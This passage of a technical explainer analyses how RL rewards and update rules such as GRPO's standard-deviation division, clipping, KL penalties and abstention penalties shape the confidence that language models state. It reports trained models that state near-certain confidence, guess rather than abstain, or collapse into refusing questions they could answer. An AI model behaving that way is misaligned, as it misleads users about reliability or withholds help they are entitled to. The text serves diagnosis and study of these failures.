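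These two ways of reasoning correspond to A and B in the example. The models stated no confidence, so it is unknown whether their stated confidence would differ between the two. If it does, selecting for one way of reasoning changes stated confidence as a matter of arithmetic, but the size of the change in a real model depends on how closely reasoning and confidence are linked.

### Confidence written before the answer

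The proof depends on the confidence figure coming after the answer. If the figure comes first, the model generates its answer from text that includes the figure, so the figure can affect whether the answer is right. The gradient on the figure may then be nonzero.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time after writing "60%" and 65% of the time after writing "90%", perhaps because the higher figure makes it less likely to abandon a sound first idea. The average reward is 0.60 for the honest figure and 0.65 for the exaggerated one, so training favours "90%". If writing "90%" instead led the model to skip a check and be right only 50% of the time, training would favour "60%". In both cases the gradient depends on which figure leads to better answers, so any match between the figure and the success probability is a coincidence.

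Placing the final report after the answer doesn't remove this effect entirely. Reasoning models often write phrases such as "I'm not sure, let me check" as they work. If such a phrase leads to a useful check, training can make it more common, and the final figure may change to match the doubt already expressed. This is an inference from the order in which a model writes its tokens. A developer can at least control where the figure appears by specifying the format.

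### Shared parameters

The second part of the gradient averages to zero, but π(c | z) can still change, even with the reasoning and answer held fixed. Many of the parameters that produce the reasoning also produce the confidence figure, so when the first part of the gradient changes them, the probabilities of the figures change as a side effect.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a formula for this kind of side effect in a simplified model. Each possible output *y* has a vector of features φ(y), and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the parameters. Under exact gradient training, the logit of *y* changes at the rate

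π(y) A(y) ‖φ(y)‖² + sum over other outputs *y′* of π(y′) A(y′) ⟨φ(y′), φ(y)⟩

The first term is the output's own contribution. The others depend on the inner product ⟨φ(y′), φ(y)⟩, which is large and positive when two outputs have similar features. An output can therefore gain probability because training rewards a different output that resembles it. If all the feature vectors were at right angles to each other, the other terms would be zero.

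The formula covers complete outputs to a single prompt and assumes a linear model instead of a neural network, so applying it to confidence figures is an extrapolation. Suppose that assured, direct solutions are right more often than hesitant ones, and that the model's internal features for an assured style overlap with those for writing "95". Training on correct answers would then make "95" more probable, even when the reasoning before it was unchanged. If the overlap were with lower figures, training would make those more probable instead. None of the studies discussed here measured this overlap for stated confidence.

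Shared parameters matter most for models that don't state their confidence during training, such as the correctness-only model of Damani and colleagues. If training changes the confidence that researchers later elicit from such a model, the change must come from differences in its reasoning and answers or from parameters used for both answering and reporting confidence.

### Drift from random sampling

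Updates that average to zero can still change what a model reports. Suppose a model writes 90 and 70 equally often after a certain answer, and one update, exaggerated for illustration, moves the difference between their logits by 1, with either direction equally likely. One figure then has a probability of 73% and the other 27%. Averaged over many training runs, each figure still has a probability of 50%, but in each run the model now writes one figure more often than the other, for reasons unrelated to the truth.

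This effect was a puzzle in machine translation before reasoning models existed. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Choshen, Fox and colleagues took 10,000 next-word distributions from a trained translation model and applied a single policy-gradient step to each, with a reward of 1 for every word. Although the expected update was zero, the average entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, fell from 2.9 to 2.85, and the ten most probable words usually gained probability. The researchers explained that a model mostly samples words to which it already assigns high probability, so most updates reinforce those words.

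Choshen and colleagues then trained a full translation system. Its score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, rose from 30.31 to 30.73 when the reward depended on translation quality and to 30.72 when the reward was always 1. They suspected that part of the benefit of reinforcement learning in translation came from sharper distributions and had little to do with the reward.

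In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) tested this suspicion by adapting a model to a new kind of text. A constant reward again sharpened the distributions but brought no notable gain in BLEU, while informative rewards raised it by up to 6.7 points. These results weaken the claim that sharpening explains the improvement in translations, but they support the narrower claim that matters for confidence reports, that a distribution can sharpen under a reward that carries no information. The sharpening was weaker when the model sampled at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more common.

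GRPO would not reproduce the constant-reward experiment, because equal rewards make every advantage zero. When Shao and colleagues set every reward to 0, training did not change the model. Under the correctness-only reward, however, the advantages vary with the answers, and each confidence figure receives the advantage of the answer before it. That advantage is largely noise as a training signal for the figure.

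Random rewards can also widen a distribution. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed GRPO with random rewards. They found that, for a choice between two options and a small update without clipping, entropy falls on average if the more common option's probability is below about 82% and rises if it is above that. A model that already writes "95%" nine times out of ten could therefore become slightly more varied. This is an average over possible updates, and an individual run can go either way.

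The number of responses per question also matters, because training learns only from what the model happens to write. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* makes this point about confidence figures in particular: a figure that never appears in the samples provides no direct evidence about how well it would have done. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group of *N* responses produces an update while missing some rare kind of correct response. If μ is the probability of a correct response and τ that of the rare kind, the chance is

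(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and 5% of its responses are correct and end in the figure "70%". The chance that a group of sampled responses produces an update but includes none of that 5% is 39% for a group of 2, 63% for 8 and 4% for 64. Very small groups often produce no update because all their responses earn the same reward, and large groups usually include the rare responses. In a simulation with 10,000 correct options, Plyusov and colleagues found that training with groups of intermediate size concentrated probability on a small subset of these options, even as the total probability of a correct response rose.

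The zero-gradient result still applies to a figure that the reward ignores. After a correct answer, a figure that the model rarely writes loses a little probability each time the model writes something else and gains much more the few times it appears. The gains and losses balance on average, but a particular run may go a long time without a gain.

This drift harms the user when it affects a habit that applies to all answers, because the model then settles on the same figure for every answer. If a model always writes 90 after one answer and always writes 60 after another, its distributions are very narrow, but its reports can still separate good answers from bad ones.

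### Clipping and the experiments with random rewards

GRPO usually makes several updates from the same batch of responses. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that wrote the responses. GRPO tracks the difference with a ratio, a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. *Clipping* limits how far one batch can change the policy. It stops the objective from raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once the ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and from lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage once the ratio falls below 1 − ε. A common value of ε is 0.2.

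These limits affect common and rare tokens differently. Suppose a model writes "90" with probability 85% and "70" with probability 5%. The upper limit for "90" is 1.2 × 85% = 102%, so its probability can rise to 100% without reaching the limit, but the downward push stops once it falls to 68%. For "70", the upward push stops at 6% and the downward push at 4%. Random pushes that would otherwise cancel can therefore make the already common figure more likely.

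Shao and colleagues proposed this to explain a surprising result. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. The share of answers with Python code rose from 65% to over 90%. When the researchers prevented clipping, for example by making only one update per batch, the share of answers with code no longer rose consistently, and accuracy showed no reliable gain. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

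A random reward is unrelated to anything in the response, and the correctness-only reward is unrelated to the confidence figure once the reasoning and answer are fixed. In the experiments with random rewards, clipping strengthened the model's existing habits across whole responses. It might do the same to the confidence figure under the correctness-only reward, in which case a model that already tends to write "95%" would write it more often.

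Chen and colleagues dispute part of this account. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model, and report similar gains for a Llama model that had learned from the outputs of a stronger one. A third explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the model can complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. That review considers the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

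The two groups disagree mostly about accuracy. They largely agree that clipping narrows the model's outputs, which matters more here. Chen and colleagues found that entropy fell steadily under random rewards with clipping and rose without it, and Shao and colleagues found that clipping concentrated the model on its existing way of reasoning. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports a similar sharpening in ordinary GRPO training and also attributes it partly to clipping. It adds that the sharpening spreads to tokens that had no influence on the answer, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. A confidence figure written after the answer is such a token, although none of these studies tracked one.

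### What a KL penalty preserves

The original GRPO penalizes the trained model for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. The penalty's effect on stated confidence follows from a more general analysis of rewards that are either 0 or 1.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that if a question has more than one correct response, infinitely many policies earn the maximum reward. A policy that always gives the same correct response earns 1, and so does any policy that divides its probability among several correct responses. The reward alone doesn't favor any of these policies over the others. Confidence figures add to the set, because "Canberra, 90%" and "Canberra, 10%" are both correct responses.

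A KL penalty removes the tie. Dymetman starts from the known result that the best policy under the penalty gives each response *y* the probability

a(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where a(y) is its probability under the starting model and *Z* makes the total equal 1. As β approaches zero, this policy approaches what Dymetman calls the *filtered model*, which is the starting model with all wrong responses removed and the others scaled up in proportion. In one of his examples, a starting model gives three correct responses probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and the filtered model gives them 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

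Dymetman does not discuss confidence, but the formula settles what happens to it. Write the response as *z* followed by *c*. The reward depends only on *z*, so the factor e^(r(z)/β) is the same for every figure that could follow a given *z*, and it cancels when we calculate the probability of each figure:

a(c | z) e^(r(z)/β) / Σ a(c′ | z) e^(r(z)/β) = a(c | z)

At the optimum, the model reports its confidence exactly as the starting model would have after the same reasoning and answer. If the starting model writes "95%" after answers that are right half the time, the penalty pulls the trained model back to "95%". If the starting model is well calibrated, the penalty preserves that calibration.

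The penalty doesn't stop selection among ways of reasoning. Suppose the two approaches in the earlier example describe repeated attempts at one question. The filtered model keeps only correct responses, of which 78% use approach A and 22% use B. Its mean stated confidence is 83%, up from 78% in the starting model. Unlike a policy that uses only A, it still states the confidence figures from both approaches.

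Real training may not reach this optimum. Dymetman argues that when β is small, the pressure to be correct outweighs the pressure to stay close to the starting model, and that a network can more easily learn to repeat a few correct responses than to reproduce all of them in the right proportions. He tested this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence was correct if its first and last tokens matched. The policy chose each token based only on the one before it, so it could not represent the filtered model exactly. At β = 0.2 it placed 97% of its probability on three of the nine correct sequences, and at β = 0.1 it placed 97% on a single one, although other policies of the same type came much closer to the filtered model. Dymetman also saw collapse at small β when the policy was flexible enough to represent the filtered model. He presents this as a qualitative prediction for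 language models, not a guarantee.

A developer who wants to preserve a good starting habit of reporting confidence might therefore choose a larger β, but a larger β also limits how much training can improve accuracy. By Dymetman's formula, a model that starts with a 50% chance of a correct response reaches 90% at the optimum when β is 0.45, but only 73% when β is 1.

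## How to tell a flat reward from other causes of overconfidence

A model that is overconfident after training may have had a flat reward, but other causes produce the same symptom. A flat reward gives no average push towards high confidence, even though drift can still move the figures. Some rewards do push, because they pay more for assured wording. Some update rules turn a strictly proper reward into a push towards 0 or 1. And some models already overstate their confidence before reinforcement learning begins. Each cause needs a different repair, so it is worth identifying the cause before replacing the reward. (Grading that rewards guessing over abstaining can also make a model look overconfident, but it acts on whether the model answers at all.)

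### Rewards that pay for confident wording

When no program can grade the responses to a request, developers often use a *reward model*, a network that learns from pairs of responses to predict which one people would choose. They then train the language model to earn high scores from it, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people tend to choose responses that sound confident, the reward model can learn to give higher scores just for sounding confident.

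Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested for this with about 3,000 pairs from RewardBench, each containing a better and a worse response to the same prompt. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the responses, with high confidence values between 7 and 10 and low ones between 0 and 3, and recorded which version scored higher. The table gives the results for two reward models, and for the second after a repair described below.

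| How often this version scored higher | ArmoRM | Llama-3 reward model | Llama-3 reward model, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse response over better one, no confidence stated | 8% | 17% | 18% |
| Worse response with high confidence over better one with low | 59% | 52% | 31% |
| High confidence over low, same better response | 97% | 97% | 64% |
| High confidence over low, same worse response | 87% | 94% | 38% |

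The last row shows that this kind of reward is improper, not flat. A reward that rises with confidence in a bad answer fails the quick check on *f* and *g*. The worse response in a pair isn't always factually wrong, but a bonus that goes to worse responses nearly as often as to better ones can't be tracking quality.

Even a small bonus for stated confidence determines the best report if the rest of the reward doesn't depend on confidence. Suppose a model gets one point for a correct answer, plus *b* × *c* whether or not the answer is right. The average reward is then *p* + *bc*, so for any positive *b* the best report is 1, whatever *p* is. If the reward also includes a Brier term, the best report is *p* + *b*/2. With *b* = 0.1, a model with a 70% chance of being right then gets the highest average reward by stating 75%.

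The clearest effect on a trained model came when Leng and colleagues asked for confidence figures during PPO training and scored the responses with the unrepaired reward model. The resulting Llama3-8B model was right 50.3% of the time on a counting task, with an ECE of 0.497 and an AUROC of 0.5. These figures imply that it stated full confidence for every answer.

Ordinary PPO training, without requests for confidence, had less consistent effects. ECE rose in 11 of 24 comparisons with the starting models and fell in 13, although Leng and colleagues write that this training worsened calibration. Part of the reason is that ECE falls when accuracy rises. When Llama3-8B reasoned step by step on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, PPO raised its accuracy from 55% to 74% and cut its ECE from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence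 rose from about 98% to nearly 100%.

The paper proposes two remedies. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model on copies of the same response with different figures, so that high confidence scores higher on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line, scores the rest of the response, and adjusts that score *r* according to the stated confidence *s*, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

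adjusted reward = *r* + 2 × (*r* − running average of *r*) × (*s* − 0.5)

| Llama3-8B | ECE, GSM8K with reasoning | Accuracy | ECE, CommonsenseQA without reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.257 | 74% | 0.173 | 76% |
| PPO-M | 0.191 | 77% | 0.121 | 77% |
| PPO-C | 0.155 | 76% | 0.046 | 77% |

Both remedies lowered ECE here without reducing accuracy, but they hardly improved discrimination. AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.52 to 0.55 with PPO-M and 0.56 with PPO-C, and on CommonsenseQA it stayed between 0.56 and 0.58. One possible reason is that PPO-C's adjusted reward is linear in *s*, so the best report is 1 for a response the model expects to score above average and 0 for one it expects to score below. The adjustment removes the one-sided bonus but doesn't reward a precise figure in between.

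Newer reward models are still biased against hedged answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench2. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers and compared these with wrong answers stated plainly. The hedge lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points. On multiple-choice mathematics, the top-ranked model scored a wrong answer higher with the hedge than without it only 0.7% of the time.

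Much of this bias lies along a single direction in the reward model's internal activations. When Fein and colleagues removed that direction, the average penalty for hedging a correct answer nearly vanished, and average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%. Removing the directions for "low", "medium" and "high" confidence had mixed results. In one reward model, it raised the correlation between the best-scoring confidence label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, though a weaker correction did no harm.

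A developer can repeat Leng and colleagues' test on any learned reward before training. The developer keeps each answer fixed, varies only the stated confidence, and averages the scores separately for right and wrong answers. The two averages estimate f(c) and g(c). If the estimate of g(c) rises with c, the reward encourages overconfidence.

### Updates that distort a strictly proper reward

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec studied events whose outcomes depend on chance, and traced overconfidence to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Each response in a group states a probability for the same event, and the reward scores them all against a single observed outcome.

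Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, the three responses in a group state probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the reward is the reversed Brier score.

| Stated probability | Reward if it happens | Reward if it doesn't | Average advantage without division | Average advantage with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | +0.017 | −0.56 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 | +0.007 | +0.16 |
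| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.023 | +0.40 |

If the event happens, the three rewards average −0.047, and the honest report of 0.7 earns 0.043 less than that. If it doesn't happen, they average −0.647, and the honest report earns 0.157 more. The honest report's average advantage is therefore 0.7 × (−0.043) + 0.3 × 0.157 = +0.017, the highest of the three. But the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.033 when the event happens and 0.131 when it doesn't. Dividing by these changes the honest report's advantages to −1.31 and +1.20, which average −0.56 with the same weights. The update now makes 0.9 more likely and 0.7 less likely.

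Under the Brier score, exaggerating a probability earns slightly more reward in most cases and much less in a few, and these large losses keep reports honest. Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation shrinks the large losses about four times as much as the small gains. In a group of only two responses, the better one gets +1 and the other gets −1, however far apart their scores are. For any event more likely than not, the higher report therefore does better on average.

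Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive the probability that the distorted update favours when groups are large. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the rewards when the event happens and σ₀ when it doesn't. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the favoured report is

(*p*/σ₁) / (*p*/σ₁ + (1 − *p*)/σ₀).

If a model states 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 equally often, this comes to about 0.90. The slope condition extends the result to any smooth strictly proper reward. When all reports lie close to some value *c*, σ₁ and σ₀ are in the ratio (1 − c) to c, because the factor *h* cancels. The formula then simplifies to

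odds of the favoured report = odds of *p* × odds of *c*,

where the odds of *x* are x/(1 − x). A model that honestly states about 0.7 for a 70% event has odds of 2.33 × 2.33, or 5.4, so the update pulls it towards 0.84. Once it states 0.84, the pull is towards 0.93, and so on towards 1. For events less likely than not, reports move towards 0.

Bereket and Leskovec observed this in a simulation with 20 kinds of event, each with its own random probability, using the logarithmic score as the reward. With the division, the model ended up stating 0.01 or 0.99, the most extreme values available. They also trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether suppressing one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. The table compares GRPO with PPO and with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other responses but doesn't divide.

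| Method | ECE, simulation | AUROC, simulation | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Accuracy was almost the same for all four methods, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would miss the problem. Changing the clipping limits in the simulation made little difference to calibration. The GRPO figure for the gene experiments may overstate what a careful developer would see, because GRPO's validation reward began to fall early in training and the researchers evaluated GRPO at the same late step as the other methods.

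The effect also appears in a much larger model, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air, which Ye and colleagues trained to search news articles and forecast events. Before training, its Brier score was 0.731, summed over all possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 2. Training with a logarithmic reward improved the score to 0.687 without the division and worsened it to 0.779 with the division, while accuracy did not differ significantly. Ye and colleagues found excessive sharpening in their runs, but they note that with more than two outcomes the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), removing the division raised a Llama model's scores for faithful confidence by 0.06 on average.

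These results probably carry over to confidence in answers, most directly when all the responses in a group give the same answer, because that answer is right or wrong for the whole group, as with a chance event. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the difference in correctness contributes much of the standard deviation, so the distortion should be smaller.

The division does not push the model towards overconfidence under the correctness-only reward, because the average update from the confidence figure is zero with or without it. A developer who replaces a flat reward with a strictly proper one but keeps the division may therefore introduce that push.

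Removing the division may not be enough. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model to predict the winner of American football games in progress. Scoring each forecast against the single final result worsened calibration, which they attribute to noise in that result and to updates that corrupt the model's written reasoning. Their model matched the betting market's calibration when they scored it against the past win rate in similar situations and kept the updates away from the reasoning. But Bereket and Leskovec's PPO and RLOO models learned calibrated probabilities from single outcomes, so noisy results don't always cause this failure.

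A developer can check an update rule by running its advantage code on simulated groups with a known *p* and averaging the advantages for each report. If the honest report doesn't have the highest average under a strictly proper reward, the fault is in the update rule.

### Overconfidence that predates reinforcement learning

Language models learn to state confidence from human text, where people choose numbers partly out of habit and partly from belief. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people favor round numbers and argues that such patterns probably bias the figures that models state. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, can add other habits if the examples seldom express doubt.

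The starting models in Leng and colleagues' experiments had been through instruction tuning but not RLHF. When Llama3-8B answered GSM8K problems without reasoning, it was right 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.86, which is possible only if it stated very high confidence for most of its wrong answers. After PPO, its accuracy was 11% and its ECE 0.88. Reinforcement learning can't have caused this error, because it was almost as large as possible before that training began. On CommonsenseQA, however, the starting models stated a wider range of confidence levels than models trained with human preferences, which mostly stated high ones. A model can therefore start out overconfident on one task and become overconfident on another during later training.

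OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 includes an early and often-cited comparison of a model's calibration before and after this stage of training. 1Cademy's *Degradation of Model Calibration from Post-Training Alignment* explains that the report's plots show the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the options in multiple-choice questions. These probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but matched it much less closely after further training that included PPO.

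The plots show the probability GPT-4 gave to each answer, not the confidence it would have stated. Suppose option A has a 70% chance of being right and option B 30%. A model that writes each answer at those rates is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If it always writes A, it is right 70% of the time, so a reward for correct answers pushes its probability of writing A towards 100%. On a calibration plot this looks like overconfidence, even if the model would still say "70%" when asked how confident it is.

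Later studies of answer probabilities found a similar pattern after Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a pretrained Mistral-7B and an instruction-tuned version were better calibrated than a version also trained with DPO. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a calibration error of 0.195 after DPO and 0.024 after further fine-tuning for calibration. Even if a model's answer probabilities are well calibrated before reinforcement learning, it may already tend to state high confidence, and the trained model could inherit that habit. Evaluators can check for this by asking the starting model to state its confidence, using the same prompt and questions as for the trained model.

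### A diagnostic order

The checks below start with those that need no training. The table shows what each cause looks like when it acts alone and the success probability is above 0.5.

| Cause | Average reward as stated confidence rises | Average advantage after a given answer | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat reward | constant | zero for every figure | less overconfident than the trained one |
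| Reward that pays for confidence | rises past the honest report | highest for high figures | less overconfident than the trained one |
| Distorting update | peaks at the honest report | highest above the honest report | less overconfident than the trained one |
| Inherited habit | any shape | any pattern | already overconfident |

The first step is to compute the expected reward for each report. For a written formula, this is the test with *f* and *g*, and for a learned reward model, it is the test with fixed answers and varied figures. The calculation should cover the whole reward used in training, because a small bonus from a reward model can make an otherwise flat reward favour certainty.

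The next step is to check whether the update rule divides by the group's standard deviation, and then to run the simulated groups. This step matters most if the first test showed that the reward is strictly proper.

The next step is to compare the starting model's average stated confidence and accuracy, separately, with the trained model's. It also helps to give the starting model the trained model's reasoning and answers and ask only for the confidence figure. If it gives the same figures as the trained model, training changed what the model writes before the figure. If its figures are lower, training changed how the model reports confidence.

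A final test is to rerun the training with a strictly proper reward and no division, keeping the data, starting model and number of steps the same. The Brier score is a good choice because, unlike some of the strictly proper rewards that Tan and colleagues describe, it penalises overstatement and understatement equally.

If the original run also used the division, a third run that changes only the reward or only the update rule will show which of them mattered. Even if the overconfidence disappears with the new reward, the flat reward may not have created it, because a strictly proper reward can also correct overconfidence that the model had before training. Ruling this out requires the comparison with the starting model.

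Repeating the flat-reward run with different random seeds gives further evidence. If stated confidence ends higher in some runs and lower in others, random drift is the likely explanation. If it rises in every run, the cause is systematic. When the reward is flat and the update is sound, the most likely cause is that confidence is linked to the ways of reasoning that training selects.

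## What threshold and abstention rewards teach

The examples so far have assumed that the model always answers. If it can also say "I don't know", the reward affects whether it answers. The correctness-only reward doesn't depend on the confidence the model reports, but it does favor guessing over abstaining. An abstention gets 0, the same as a wrong answer, while an answer with success probability *p* gets *p* on average, so guessing has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is above 0. For example, a model with a 2% chance of being right gets 0.02 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining.

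### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses this arithmetic to explain why language models still state falsehoods with confidence. The errors begin in pretraining, because some facts are too rare for a model to distinguish from plausible falsehoods. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but developers mostly compare models by accuracy, which counts an abstention as a failure. Whatever probabilities the model assigns, at least one possible answer has some chance of being correct, so giving that answer scores better on average than abstaining. Of the ten popular evaluations that Kalai and colleagues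 examined, only one gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

The results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, illustrate the problem. In the last column, each wrong answer loses one point.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

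o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini in the table, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the table therefore came from abstaining rather than from a lack of knowledge.

This argument is mainly about evaluations, which affect what models and methods developers keep. The same incentive acts more directly when correctness is the training reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and it soon almost stopped abstaining. Under GRPO, a group of only wrong answers and abstentions produces no update, because all its rewards are equal. Only groups with at least one correct answer train the model to guess, but it also began guessing on questions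 it could not answer. On the hardest test questions, nearly all of its responses were wrong answers.

### The penalty that sets a threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues recommend is an old one, a penalty for wrong answers. In their quiz, described earlier, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). The average reward for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

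This is positive when *p* is above *t*, negative when it is below, and zero when they are equal. Answering therefore does at least as well as abstaining exactly when *p* is at least *t*. C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the average reward for answering is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3.

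| Success probability | Average reward for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.00 | abstain |
| 0.74 | −0.04 | abstain |
| 0.76 | +0.04 | answer |
| 0.99 | +0.96 | answer |

A developer can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 for a correct answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then *p*, so the model does better by answering than by abstaining when *p* is greater than *t*.

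### What a single threshold leaves untrained

The last two rows of the table lead to the same behaviour. The model answers whether its confidence is 0.76 or 0.99, and the user can't tell which it is. Below the threshold, the model abstains at both 0.10 and 0.74, and the user can't tell those apart either. If the model also writes a confidence figure, the figure doesn't affect the reward, so it is as untrained as it was under the correctness-only reward.

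In reward-pair notation, answering is a report above *t* and abstaining is a report below it, so this is a weakly proper threshold reward, flat on each side of *t*. It trains even the position of the threshold only weakly, because a model that answers at 0.74 confidence when it should abstain loses just 0.04 on average.

This coarse signal is enough if there is only one decision and its costs are fixed. Suppose a company's help desk sends a human agent every question the model declines, and a wrong answer costs the company three times what a correct one saves. The model should then answer whether its confidence is 0.76 or 0.99, and a reward with a threshold of 0.75 trains it to do so.

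Training at a single threshold isn't enough if users differ in how much error they can tolerate. Suppose a student looking for a hint has a threshold of 0.5, a pharmacist checking a dose has one of 0.95, and both use a model trained at 0.75. The model abstains at *p* = 0.6, although the student would have gained 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average from an answer. It answers at *p* = 0.8, although the pharmacist would lose 19 points if the answer is wrong and 3 points on average. If the model reported its confidence honestly, each user could decide which answers to use.

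### Experiments with a fixed penalty

TruthRL, the training method Wei and colleagues propose, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, the average reward for answering is 2*p* − 1, so the threshold is 0.5, as Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIAR*. Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining. With a reward of *a*, answering has a higher average reward than abstaining when *p* is above (1 + *a*)/2.

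The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model receives retrieved documents. The last two columns give each model's score for a user with a threshold of 0.5 and for one with a threshold of 0.75.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct − wrong | Correct − 3 × wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 | −81.7 |
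| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 | −58.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | +3.1 |

Abstention rises with the threshold, so this reward does affect training. Compared with right-or-wrong grading, TruthRL halved the share of wrong answers on CRAG and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. On average across four question sets, it reduced wrong answers from 47.7% to 18.8% and correct answers from 52.2% to 44.4%. On the hardest CRAG questions, it abstained 84.5% of the time.

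Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. But they judge this by correct answers minus wrong answers, which is the score this reward trains the model to maximize. For a user with a threshold of 0.75, the model in the last row is better. A developer who trains with a single threshold is therefore favoring users who have that threshold.

### How an abstention reward can go wrong

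A penalty can also teach a model to refuse questions that it could answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse a model that answers with probability *s* and abstains otherwise. Training changes the logit for answering in proportion to

s(1 − s) × (average reward for answering).

Suppose the model starts by answering almost every question, and its average success probability is below *t*. Answering then loses points on average, so training makes it less likely. Because the model uses many of the same parameters for every question, it also becomes less likely to answer questions it would get right. Once the probability of answering, *s*, falls to 0.01, the factor s(1 − s) in the gradient is also about 0.01, so those questions can barely raise *s* again. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't help much, because its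 gradient contains the same factor.

In a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the penalty made the model stop answering questions it could still solve, within ten training steps. The average reward rises towards zero during such a collapse, so the training curve looks like progress. The theory depends on questions sharing parameters, and Che and colleagues prove that a model with a separate parameter for each question would not collapse. Their proofs cover simplified models, and the researchers say that even the most general version does not cover an ordinary transformer.

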